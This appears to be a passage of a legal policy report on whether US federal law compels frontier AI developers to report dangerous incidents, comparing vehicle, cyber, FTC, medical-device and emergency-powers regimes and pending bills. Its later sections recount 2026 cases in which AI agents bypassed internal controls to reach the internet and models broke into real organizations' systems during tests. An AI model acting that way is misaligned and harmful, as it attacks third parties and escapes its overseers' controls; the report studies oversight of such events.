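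NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems and 130 involving automated driving systems over about ten months. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, filed with the budget office in May 2026, estimates that companies will send 9,574 reports a year, including 445 updates. The initial reports would cover about 3,700 Level 2 crashes and 5,400 crashes of automated driving systems. The forecasts are based partly on past reports, and NHTSA considered the Level 2 figure a high-end estimate.

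### How the 2025 amendment narrowed the order

NHTSA issued the third amendment on April 24, 2025, and it took effect on June 16. Before then, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, put someone in the hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and ten days to send an update. The amendment replaced these deadlines with the five-day deadline and the monthly updates. It also ended the requirement to report Level 2 crashes in which a tow-away was the only trigger. Companies once had to report every crash of an automated driving system, but the amendment excused some that caused only minor damage.

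Other changes removed paperwork with little loss of information. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and usually only one company has to report each crash. NHTSA found that duplicate reports had added little and sometimes confused its investigators. It estimated that the reporting burden would fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208, although part of that drop came from better estimates and companies' growing experience.

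NHTSA relaxed the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly serious crash. These reasons are reasonable for cars, but they depend on voluntary cooperation and on harm that has usually stopped by the time anyone files a report. An AI model that is still attacking computers would call for a much shorter deadline.

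The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. In 2026, the agency asked for comments on extending the data collection. It received 14, most of them supportive, and decided to keep the current terms.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed data will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints, so its vehicles may look more dangerous. AI incident reports would be skewed in the same way if some developers monitored their models closely and others did not.

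The order covers almost nothing that frontier developers do outside vehicles. It also applies only to crashes, so it creates no duty to report when a system runs a red light and hits nothing, though NHTSA may still investigate. Leaving out near misses would be a larger omission for frontier AI, where the aim is often to learn of a danger before it causes harm.

### Cyber incident reports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closest to covering an AI model that breaks into computers. It calls for companies in 16 sectors, including energy, finance and information technology, to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They will have to report an incident within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it occurred, and any ransom payment within 24 hours of paying it.

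These duties are not yet in force, because Congress left CISA to define which companies and incidents they cover. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for a final one. It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

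The proposal would cover any company in one of the sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet certain criteria. In the proposal, CISA estimated that about 316,000 organizations would be covered. The large frontier developers would probably be among them as information technology companies. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many participants at CISA's June town halls urged it to drop the size test. CISA did not commit to dropping it. Even without that test, a developer that sells its models to the federal government could be covered, because the proposal's criteria for the information technology sector include supplying information technology to federal agencies.

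The Act covers a model's break-in less directly, because the duty to report falls on the company that experiences the incident. An incident is reportable if it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, seriously affects safety, significantly disrupts operations, or involves a significant compromise of a third party such as a supplier. If a developer's model causes such an incident by breaking into a hospital's network, the hospital has to report it, but the developer does not have to report merely because its model was the attacker.

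The developer might have its own duty to report if the model also compromised the developer's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. OpenAI arguably experienced an incident when the agents bypassed its controls, because the Act's definition includes actually jeopardizing an information system "without lawful authority". The incident would still have to be substantial, and it is uncertain whether CISA would treat a company's own software as an intruder.

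CISA can't fine a company simply for failing to report. It can request the information, issue a subpoena if the company does not respond, and ask the Justice Department to enforce the subpoena in court. The Act also gives companies some reason to cooperate, because it exempts reports from public records requests and, as Fein and colleagues note, limits regulators' ability to bring enforcement actions based on the reports' contents.

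Two narrower cyber reporting duties are already in force. Public companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. Cleared defense contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. Like CIRCIA, these rules concern security breaches, and none of the three requires a developer to report that a model deceived its testers or can help design a weapon.

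### Federal Trade Commission orders

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act covers a much wider range of subjects. It lets the Commission order companies to file "annual or special" reports about their business, conduct and practices, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. The section applies to most commercial companies, but not to banks or common carriers.

The Commission has used this power on AI developers twice in recent years. In January 2024, it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships, and gave them 45 days to respond. In September 2025, it sent orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The second set asked how the companies tested and monitored their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, before and after release. The answers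 would include some of the same material as capability and incident reports, but only about harm to children and teenagers. The Commission did not need approval from the White House budget office for these seven orders, because that requirement applies only when a set of questions goes to ten or more recipients.

A section 6(b) order is normally a one-time inquiry with a deadline set by the Commission. The Commission can also require recurring reports, since the statute mentions annual ones. In the 1970s it collected yearly financial reports from several hundred large manufacturers, and a federal appeals court upheld the program in 1978. That program is a better precedent for regular reporting than anything the Commerce Department could cite under section 705. It is less helpful for emergencies, because the Commission would have to specify in advance which events required immediate notice.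 Nobody has tested whether section 6(b) supports such a standing duty.

The penalty for not answering is weak. It starts only 30 days after a notice of default and is about $700 a day, roughly a fortieth of NHTSA's maximum. The Commission can also ask a court to order compliance, which is a more serious threat to a large company. The main gap for frontier AI is that the Commission has to know what to ask and whom. A developer that discovers an unexpected danger has no duty under section 6(b) to report it unless the Commission asks.

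### Medical-device reports

Under 21 U.S.C. 360i and the FDA's regulations, a medical-device manufacturer must report within 30 calendar days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. The deadline shortens to five working days when the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must separately report such deaths and serious injuries within ten days.

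These rules already apply to AI products that count as devices, such as software that looks for tumors in scans. But a single wrong answer may not be a malfunction, which the regulations define as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A program that the manufacturer describes as 95% accurate will be wrong one time in 20 when it works as specified. The manufacturer must still report a wrong answer that may have contributed to a patient's death.

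Failure to report is a federal offense, and the FDA can also seek civil penalties. The statute caps these at $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. Civil penalties apply to reporting failures only if the company departed from the rules significantly or knowingly, or created a risk to public health.

The largest gap concerns general-purpose models. Whether software is a device depends mainly on whether its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or another medical use. If someone asks an ordinary chatbot about chest pain and dies from following its advice, the developer would probably have no duty to report the death if it had not marketed the chatbot for medical use, even if the person used it exactly as a patient would use a medical product.

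### Emergency powers and foreign cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a different way to learn about training runs. Its rule would have required American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers. A cloud company would also have had 15 days to report any known transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model usable for malicious cyber activity. The report would have described the customer and the training run. American cloud companies would have had to make sure their foreign resellers reported too.

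The department relied on the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat investigate, regulate or block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Violators face a civil penalty of about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and willful violators face up to 20 years in prison. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the training-run reports, but the instruction to verify customers came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

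The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling does little to weaken a reporting duty of this kind. The Act never mentions tariffs, but it expressly allows a president exercising its powers to require any person to keep records and provide complete information about a covered transaction, "in the form of reports or otherwise". A court would therefore not have to infer a reporting power from the word "regulate".

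The ruling is a larger obstacle to more ambitious uses of the Act. Before the decision, the Institute for Law & AI counted the Act among the most promising existing powers for overseeing frontier AI, including both tracking and licensing. A president who tried to license models under the power to "regulate" transactions would now face the same objection as the tariffs did, and possibly the major questions doctrine as well.

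The statute itself sets two other limits. The transaction must involve a foreign interest, so a cloud rule cannot cover an American developer that trains a model for itself on American computers. The Act also bars the president from regulating trade in "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A cloud company could argue that the exception covers AI models. That argument seems weak against a rule about renting computing power but would be stronger against a rule about publishing or sharing a model.

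### The 2026 test break-ins

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden data by attacking a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model took credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. The third scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

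Anthropic identified all three incidents on July 24 and notified the organizations on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. None of these federal statutes would have required Anthropic to tell the government without being asked.

| Legal power | Would it have compelled a report from Anthropic? |
|---|---|
| Vehicle safety law | No. The incidents involved no vehicle |
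| CIRCIA | No. The rule was not in force, and as proposed it puts the duty on the victim |
| Section 6(b) | Only if the Commission had sent Anthropic an order |
| Medical-device law | No. The models were not medical devices |
| Emergency economic powers | No. The proposed cloud rule concerned foreign customers' training runs |
| Investor disclosure rule | No. Anthropic was not a public company |
| Defense contractors' rule | Probably not. Anthropic ran the tests on infrastructure separate from its sensitive internal systems |

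If CIRCIA had been in force as proposed, the government might have heard from the victims. An organization that Anthropic notified on July 27 would have had until July 30 to report the break-in, if it was in a covered sector and the damage was substantial. But it would have known about the break-in only because Anthropic had volunteered the information. The Commerce Department could have demanded an account under section 705, and the Federal Trade Commission under section 6(b), but each would first have had to learn that something had happened.

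A five-day rule for AI developers, modeled on NHTSA's, would have required a report by July 29. It would have worked less well for a fourth break-in, which took place in January 2026. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August, according to its September assessment (Anthropic, 2026). NHTSA's deadline runs from the day a company has notice, so a similar AI rule would have allowed the break-in to go unreported for seven months. The rule would also have favored developers that never search their records, because Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and a company that skipped such a review would have had nothing to report. An incident rule for frontier AI would therefore also need to require some monitoring.

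The September assessment also shows why updates matter. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). After further experiments, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their targets were real. A government that received only the July account would have been misled about the cause.

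The state laws written for frontier developers may not fully close the gap. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found it "far from clear" that OpenAI's Hugging Face breach triggered existing incident reporting laws.

In October, the White House moved toward compulsory reporting. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the change to Anthropic's reports of incidents involving government systems. Of the existing statutes that could support such a mandate, section 705 and section 6(b) are the most likely to cover questions about these incidents, but neither clearly supports a permanent duty to report such incidents as they happen.

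## What Congress can require and what it must write into the law

Congress almost certainly has the constitutional power to close the gap in the older statutes by passing a law that requires frontier developers to report dangerous incidents and capabilities. It would be harder to write a law that still works after a change of president, a court challenge or a new way of training models.

### Why the commerce power reaches AI development

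The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. The Supreme Court has long read this power to cover the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things that move in it, and activities that substantially affect it. Frontier developers buy chips from abroad, run data centers in several states and sell access to their models nationwide.

Under *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), a developer would have little room to argue that training a model inside one building, for its own use, is not commerce. The Supreme Court held in that case that Congress could ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own medical use, because home growing as a whole could affect the national market. Training a frontier model has a far more obvious effect on the markets for chips and electricity.

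The commerce power has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, partly because having a gun there was not economic activity and partly because the law did not require proof of a link to interstate commerce in each case. In 2012, five justices concluded that the commerce power does not let Congress make people enter a market by buying health insurance. Neither limit is a serious obstacle to a reporting law for companies that already do business across the country. The argument that a law exceeds the commerce power had more force against the Corporate Transparency Act, which made companies report their owners merely because they existed.

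The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed current proposal, guards against a *Lopez* challenge by covering only developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". But it also covers only models "made available or used" in such commerce. A developer could argue that a model still in training is neither, so the developer need not report the model's escape. Congress could prevent this argument by also covering models that a developer is training for such use.

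### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Nobody in 2026 can list every dangerous capability that models will have in 2030, so Congress has to leave some decisions to an agency. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide those decisions.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect contributions from telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet service, and the Commission used a private company to help calculate the amounts. A federal appeals court called the contributions a "misbegotten tax", as SCOTUSblog recounts. The Supreme Court reversed that court's decision 6–3, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* (2025). Justice Kagan's majority opinion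 reaffirmed that Congress may delegate if its instructions sufficiently constrain the agency, as The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* explains. The majority did not require Congress to set a figure, and it read the statute's call for "sufficient" contributions as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

The intelligible principle test is easy to pass. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) counts only two statutes that the Supreme Court has struck down for lack of an intelligible principle, both in 1935. However, four justices signaled support for a stricter rule in 2019, and *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that none of the precedents rules out striking down a statute in the future. A careful drafter would therefore put the main choices in the statute, even though current law does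 not require it.

Both bills compared below should satisfy the constitutional limits on delegation. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) delegates more than the FRONTIER Act. It lets the Secretary of Commerce decide which models to cover, but requires the Secretary to look for significant risks to national security or public safety and to give particular weight to a list of dangerous behaviors and capabilities. The FRONTIER Act gives private auditors a formal role, much as the phone subsidy program used a private company. That should be lawful because the auditors only assess and recommend, while the government licenses them and issues any orders.

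### Two bills compared

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act to create a full system of oversight. Moran, a Republican, wrote a bill that covers only reporting. According to PYMNTS, he believed a separate bill could win support from both parties and move faster.

| Clause | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) |
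|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger companies | Developers the Secretary designates by regulation |
| Incidents | Theft of or tampering with model weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | Attempts to evade control, theft of weights, some near misses |
| Capabilities | Summaries of the risks of internal use, normally every three months (large developers); public report at release | Cyber, weapons and AI-research capabilities, reported as the developer learns of them |
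| Deadline for incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 7 days; faster for an imminent or ongoing risk |
| Changing the thresholds | The department may only raise them | The Secretary sets them |
| Exemption from public records requests | Outside verifiers' assessments only | All submissions |
| Limits on use against the developer | None | Broad |
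| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |
| Funding | Fees to cover the cost of registering developers | None specified |

Neither bill requires a training-run report of the kind the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to register before developing a frontier model, but the registration covers the developer's owners and contact details, not its training plans.

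### Who must report

A threshold written into the statute prevents an unwilling administration from suspending the law by never issuing a rule. Under Moran's bill, nobody has to report until the Secretary designates the first models. The bill allows 180 days for that, but CISA has already missed its deadline for the cyber incident rule by more than a year. The FRONTIER Act has a smaller version of the same problem. Developers must file incident reports through a "mechanism" that a new Under Secretary of Commerce has to set up, and if the mechanism is never set up, they could claim that they had nowhere to file. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that tells developers to send their reports to the department in writing until the mechanism exists.

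Tests based on a company's size can also let some developers avoid a law's requirements. The FRONTIER Act's duties to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register apply only to a developer that, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would be exempt from these duties, though it would still have to report incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced with Moran, has a larger gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover an operator only if the system had earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt most new systems when they are least understood.

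### Who can change the threshold

Compute thresholds go out of date, so Congress has to decide who may revise them. A 2025 bill, which used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations, took the strictest approach. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would stop an agency from quietly nullifying the law by changing the definition, but it would also make every update as hard to pass as a new statute.

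The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which protects companies from a sudden expansion of the law. But training is becoming more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028, far below the threshold. The Under Secretary is supposed to take such advances into account but could not lower the threshold in response. A better clause would allow changes in both directions and have Congress set an upper limit, so that no administration could raise the threshold so high that the law covered nobody.

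The bill does make abuse harder. Any increase must go through notice and comment and aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. It could not erase earlier obligations or take effect for at least 180 days. A court could set aside an increase that violated these requirements.

### Which events trigger a report

As worded, the Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the 2026 Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The bill would require incident reports within 15 days, but only for incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only for systems offered to third parties. The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

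*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the FRONTIER Act's four triggers require no actual harm. The OpenAI breach would probably count as "loss of control", since the agents had bypassed the company's own restrictions. Anthropic's break-ins are harder to classify, because the bill does not define loss of control and the models were attacking targets as instructed, although the targets turned out to be real.

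Moran's bill would more clearly cover both cases. It excludes bad behavior that a test was designed to produce, but only if the model was not in production and the behavior did not indicate how the model would act in deployment. A developer that successfully claimed this exclusion would still have to report a capability that could materially help attacks on important software. The bill also covers near misses in which only luck prevented harm. These triggers are broad, and every strong coding model might meet the one for cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department could then receive so many routine reports that it overlooks urgent ones.

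The safest drafting would define any testing exception by what happens in the test. A developer should not have to report every simulated attack, but it should have to report when a model reaches a real system without permission, whatever the developer intended.

### When the deadline starts

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The seven-day deadline in Moran's bill starts on a similar basis. A company therefore cannot wait for a complete investigation before it reports. Moran's bill also requires supplemental reports as new facts emerge.

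The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to publish how they identify and respond to incidents, which would partly oblige them to look for incidents. The government would set minimum standards for these plans, and an outside auditor would check compliance each year. Moran's bill has no equivalent requirements.

### Secrecy and the use of reports

A confidentiality clause protects trade secrets and keeps outsiders from obtaining details of a weakness before the developer fixes it. Moran's bill exempts every submission from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal law on public records requests, and from state and local disclosure laws. The FRONTIER Act restricts access to incident reports inside the government but gives a public-records exemption only to outside verifiers' assessments. FOIA already protects many commercial secrets, but it may not cover a whole incident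 report. State attorneys general may also receive the reports under the FRONTIER Act, which does not override state public records laws.

Even the FRONTIER Act's exemption for assessments may be defective. Since 2009, FOIA has required any new statutory exemption to cite the paragraph of FOIA that allows it. The FRONTIER Act cites only FOIA as a whole, while Moran's bill cites the paragraph. A court might still uphold the exemption because Congress's intent is obvious, but a one-line correction would avoid a lawsuit over it.

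Secrecy also makes it easier for an administration to hide bad news. Moran's bill would require the Secretary to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk. The FRONTIER Act requires only an annual summary for Congress and the president, starting in 2028, with the companies' names removed.

The bills differ most on whether the government may use a report against the company that filed it. Moran's bill bars the use of a report as evidence against the developer and forbids any government to use the information to regulate that developer. Officials could still act to prevent a danger, enforce the reporting duty, or prove a violation from independent evidence. These limits remove a strong reason for developers to stay silent. But the ban on regulation goes too far, because a developer could argue that Commerce may not write a safety rule based on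 what it learned from the reports. The FRONTIER Act has no such limits, so a company's lawyers would probably advise it to reveal as little as possible. A sensible compromise would keep the report out of court but allow agencies to use the information when writing general rules.

### Penalties, money and the word "shall"

A developer that concealed one incident for 100 days after the deadline could face a penalty of up to $100 million under the FRONTIER Act and up to $200 million under Moran's bill.

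The government also has to be willing to collect them. Under Moran's bill, only federal officials can enforce the duty, so a hostile administration could make it ineffective by not enforcing it. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general sue as well, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put their suits on hold. An administration could therefore delay the state suits by filing a weak case and pursuing it slowly.

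Employees can also expose what a company conceals. The June 2026 draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the bill as introduced does not. The bill would let anyone submit an incident report in confidence, but it would not protect an employee who did so from being fired.

A durable law must also provide money for staff to read the reports. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to charge large developers fees "sufficient" to run the registration system. After *Consumers' Research*, that standard should survive a nondelegation challenge. But the fees would not pay for reviewing incidents, and the bill does not expressly let the department spend them without a further appropriation. A later Congress or administration could therefore underfund the office without changing the law.

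The choice between "shall" and "may" also affects how easily an administration can evade the law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can compel an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but not one that the law leaves to the agency's choice. An executive order cannot make a required action optional. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to issue several regulations within 180 days and to review every report from a developer. However, it uses "may" for the regulations that set out how state attorneys general opt in. Their right to opt in depends on those regulations, so an administration could keep the states out by refusing to write them.

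Finally, a durable law should have no expiry date, and neither bill has one. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, like section 705, shows the danger of including one. Congress passed the Act for ten years, and it is now in force only through short extensions, the latest of which ends on December 11, 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations have asked Congress to renew it through 2035.

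### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress has not enacted any of these bills, and all of them will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Eleven other or related AI bills may have got further, since they cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

| Bill | Reporting duty | Latest known status |
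|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Incidents and capabilities | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Incidents and capabilities | Sent to House Energy and Commerce on June 25 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents | In House Homeland Security |
| American AI Security Act | Training, safety tests and release plans | Introduced November 10; in House committees |

The American AI Security Act goes beyond reporting. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day National Security Agency review before release, which the government could extend by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Imposing these requirements under an old statute would invite a major questions challenge, but Congress can expressly authorize them.

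Any AI law this year would most likely pass as part of the defense bill, because Congress passes that bill every year. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) lists three AI-related measures that negotiators had agreed to attach, all on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. None is a reporting law for model developers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate proposal that would have the defense secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but there is no sign that negotiators have added it.

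The November elections improved the prospects for a stronger bill in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They will control the committees, which can subpoena companies without a new law. But they will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate.

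President Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. A veto is not certain, since the White House moved toward mandatory reporting in October. A short bill on incident reports would probably have a better chance than one that lets officials stop a release.

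### The arguments over a federal law

OpenAI called in June 2026 for binding federal testing and audits. Under a binding rule, unlike a voluntary promise, a developer cannot save time and money by skipping tests that its competitors carry out. Skeptics can reply that a leading company favors rules it already meets, and that auditors who depend on its fees will go easy on it. The FRONTIER Act answers part of this by barring financial ties between a developer and its compliance auditor and requiring an annual government study of verifiers' independence. But the largest developers would still choose which licensed verifier to hire, so the concern about lenient auditors remains reasonable.

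Many companies and some legislators want a single, light federal standard. In March, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued on December 1 that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress could make the rules consistent by matching the strongest state protections.

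Schruers is right that several forms and deadlines for the same incident waste time, but this justifies only a common form and deadline, not a light duty. The CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 adds little to the case for one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity, and the estimate concerns state AI laws in general. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive, but Obernolte had not agreed.

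Another objection is that reporting favors large incumbents, which can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over far more revenue. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replied that it covers only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The likely cost of reporting alone also weakens the objection. The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate came to about 333 hours a year per developer, or about $100,000 at $300 an hour. That is 0.01% of the billion dollars in spending that helps define a large developer. Audits would cost much more, but the most demanding ones apply only to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

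The objection is stronger for a startup that fine-tunes someone else's openly released model. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used in the original training as well as in later changes, and does not make clear whether a company that made only the changes has "trained" a frontier model. If such a company has, a firm with ten employees could face the same 72-hour deadline and daily penalties as OpenAI. Moran's bill handles this better because it covers a company that modifies a model only if the Secretary determines that the changes brought the model over a threshold.

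## Constitutional limits on forced disclosure

A reporting law can fall well within the commerce power and still violate the Bill of Rights. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and the Fourth protects them from unreasonable searches. The Fifth requires the government to pay for property it takes, and trade secrets can count as property. These limits also apply to the states, and most of the recent cases concern California laws.

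The legal risk depends mainly on what the government demands. A developer would have little chance of blocking a requirement to report facts confidentially to a regulator. It would have a better chance against a requirement to publish those facts, and the best chance against a requirement to publish its opinion of how dangerous its models are.

### Facts given to a regulator in confidence

Regulators can demand a written report without a warrant or even a suspicion of wrongdoing. The Supreme Court established this in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), after the Federal Trade Commission used section 6(b) to demand reports from salt producers on how they were obeying an earlier order. Justice Jackson wrote that an agency may investigate just because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must be within the agency's authority, reasonably relevant and not too indefinite.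 The Commission also used section 6(b) on chatbot companies in 2025.

Demands for the date, size and location of a training run, or for the results of named safety tests, easily pass this test. The open-ended questions in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have been easier to challenge as too indefinite.

*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) is the closest Supreme Court precedent for requiring reports above a compute threshold. Treasury rules required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they looked suspicious. The Court upheld the requirement 6–3. Two justices in the majority warned that significantly extending it would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records reveal much about a customer's life.

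That warning matters for reports that contain users' data. In 2019, a federal judge in New York blocked a city ordinance that would have required home-sharing platforms to hand over data about their hosts every month. A developer could challenge a demand for its users' conversations in bulk on similar grounds, but not a demand for only its own test results.

Courts are less consistent about whether requiring a confidential report raises a First Amendment problem. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected an investment manager's objection to disclosing its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because only the Commission would see them. By that reasoning, courts would apply little scrutiny to a requirement to report AI capabilities confidentially.

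*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) shows that a disclosure requirement can be unconstitutional even if the government promises to keep the information confidential. California made charities give its attorney general the names of their major donors, and the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of these confidential filings online. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3. It applied "exacting scrutiny", under which a disclosure rule must have a substantial relation to an important government interest and be narrowly tailored to it. California lost largely because it collected donors' names from tens of thousands of charities a year and hardly ever used them to detect fraud.

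The decision protects freedom of association, so it would not apply directly to a model's test results. It could apply if a regulator demanded the names of people who fund a nonprofit testing group. California also collected more information than it used. To avoid the same problem, an AI regulator should be able to explain who will read each item in a report and what they will do with it.

### Inspections and access to model weights

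The government faces stricter constitutional limits when it inspects a company's records itself than when it requires the company to report. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. The justices did not question the city's power to make hotels keep the records.

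The Court allows more warrantless inspection in "closely regulated" industries, but it has recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Frontier AI developers would have a strong argument that their industry does not qualify, because it is so lightly regulated.

A written report is easier to compel than an inspection. The company sees the question first, can usually contest it in court, searches its own files and hands over only the answer, while an inspector in a data center sees whatever is there. Without consent or an emergency, an inspector normally needs a warrant, as the Supreme Court held for workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). The agency can get one by showing that it chose the site under a neutral plan. The same limits apply to Section 705's power to inspect premises.

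Unlike a report, a copy of the model weights would let officials, or anyone who stole it from them, use the model for any purpose. A developer could argue that demanding the weights is excessive if test results would answer the same question. It could also claim compensation under *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes part of a raisin crop. It is unclear whether copying a file counts as a physical taking, because the developer keeps the original. A law could avoid much of this dispute by letting officials test the model on the developer's computers, under an order that the developer can contest before complying.

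### Why companies cannot refuse to incriminate themselves

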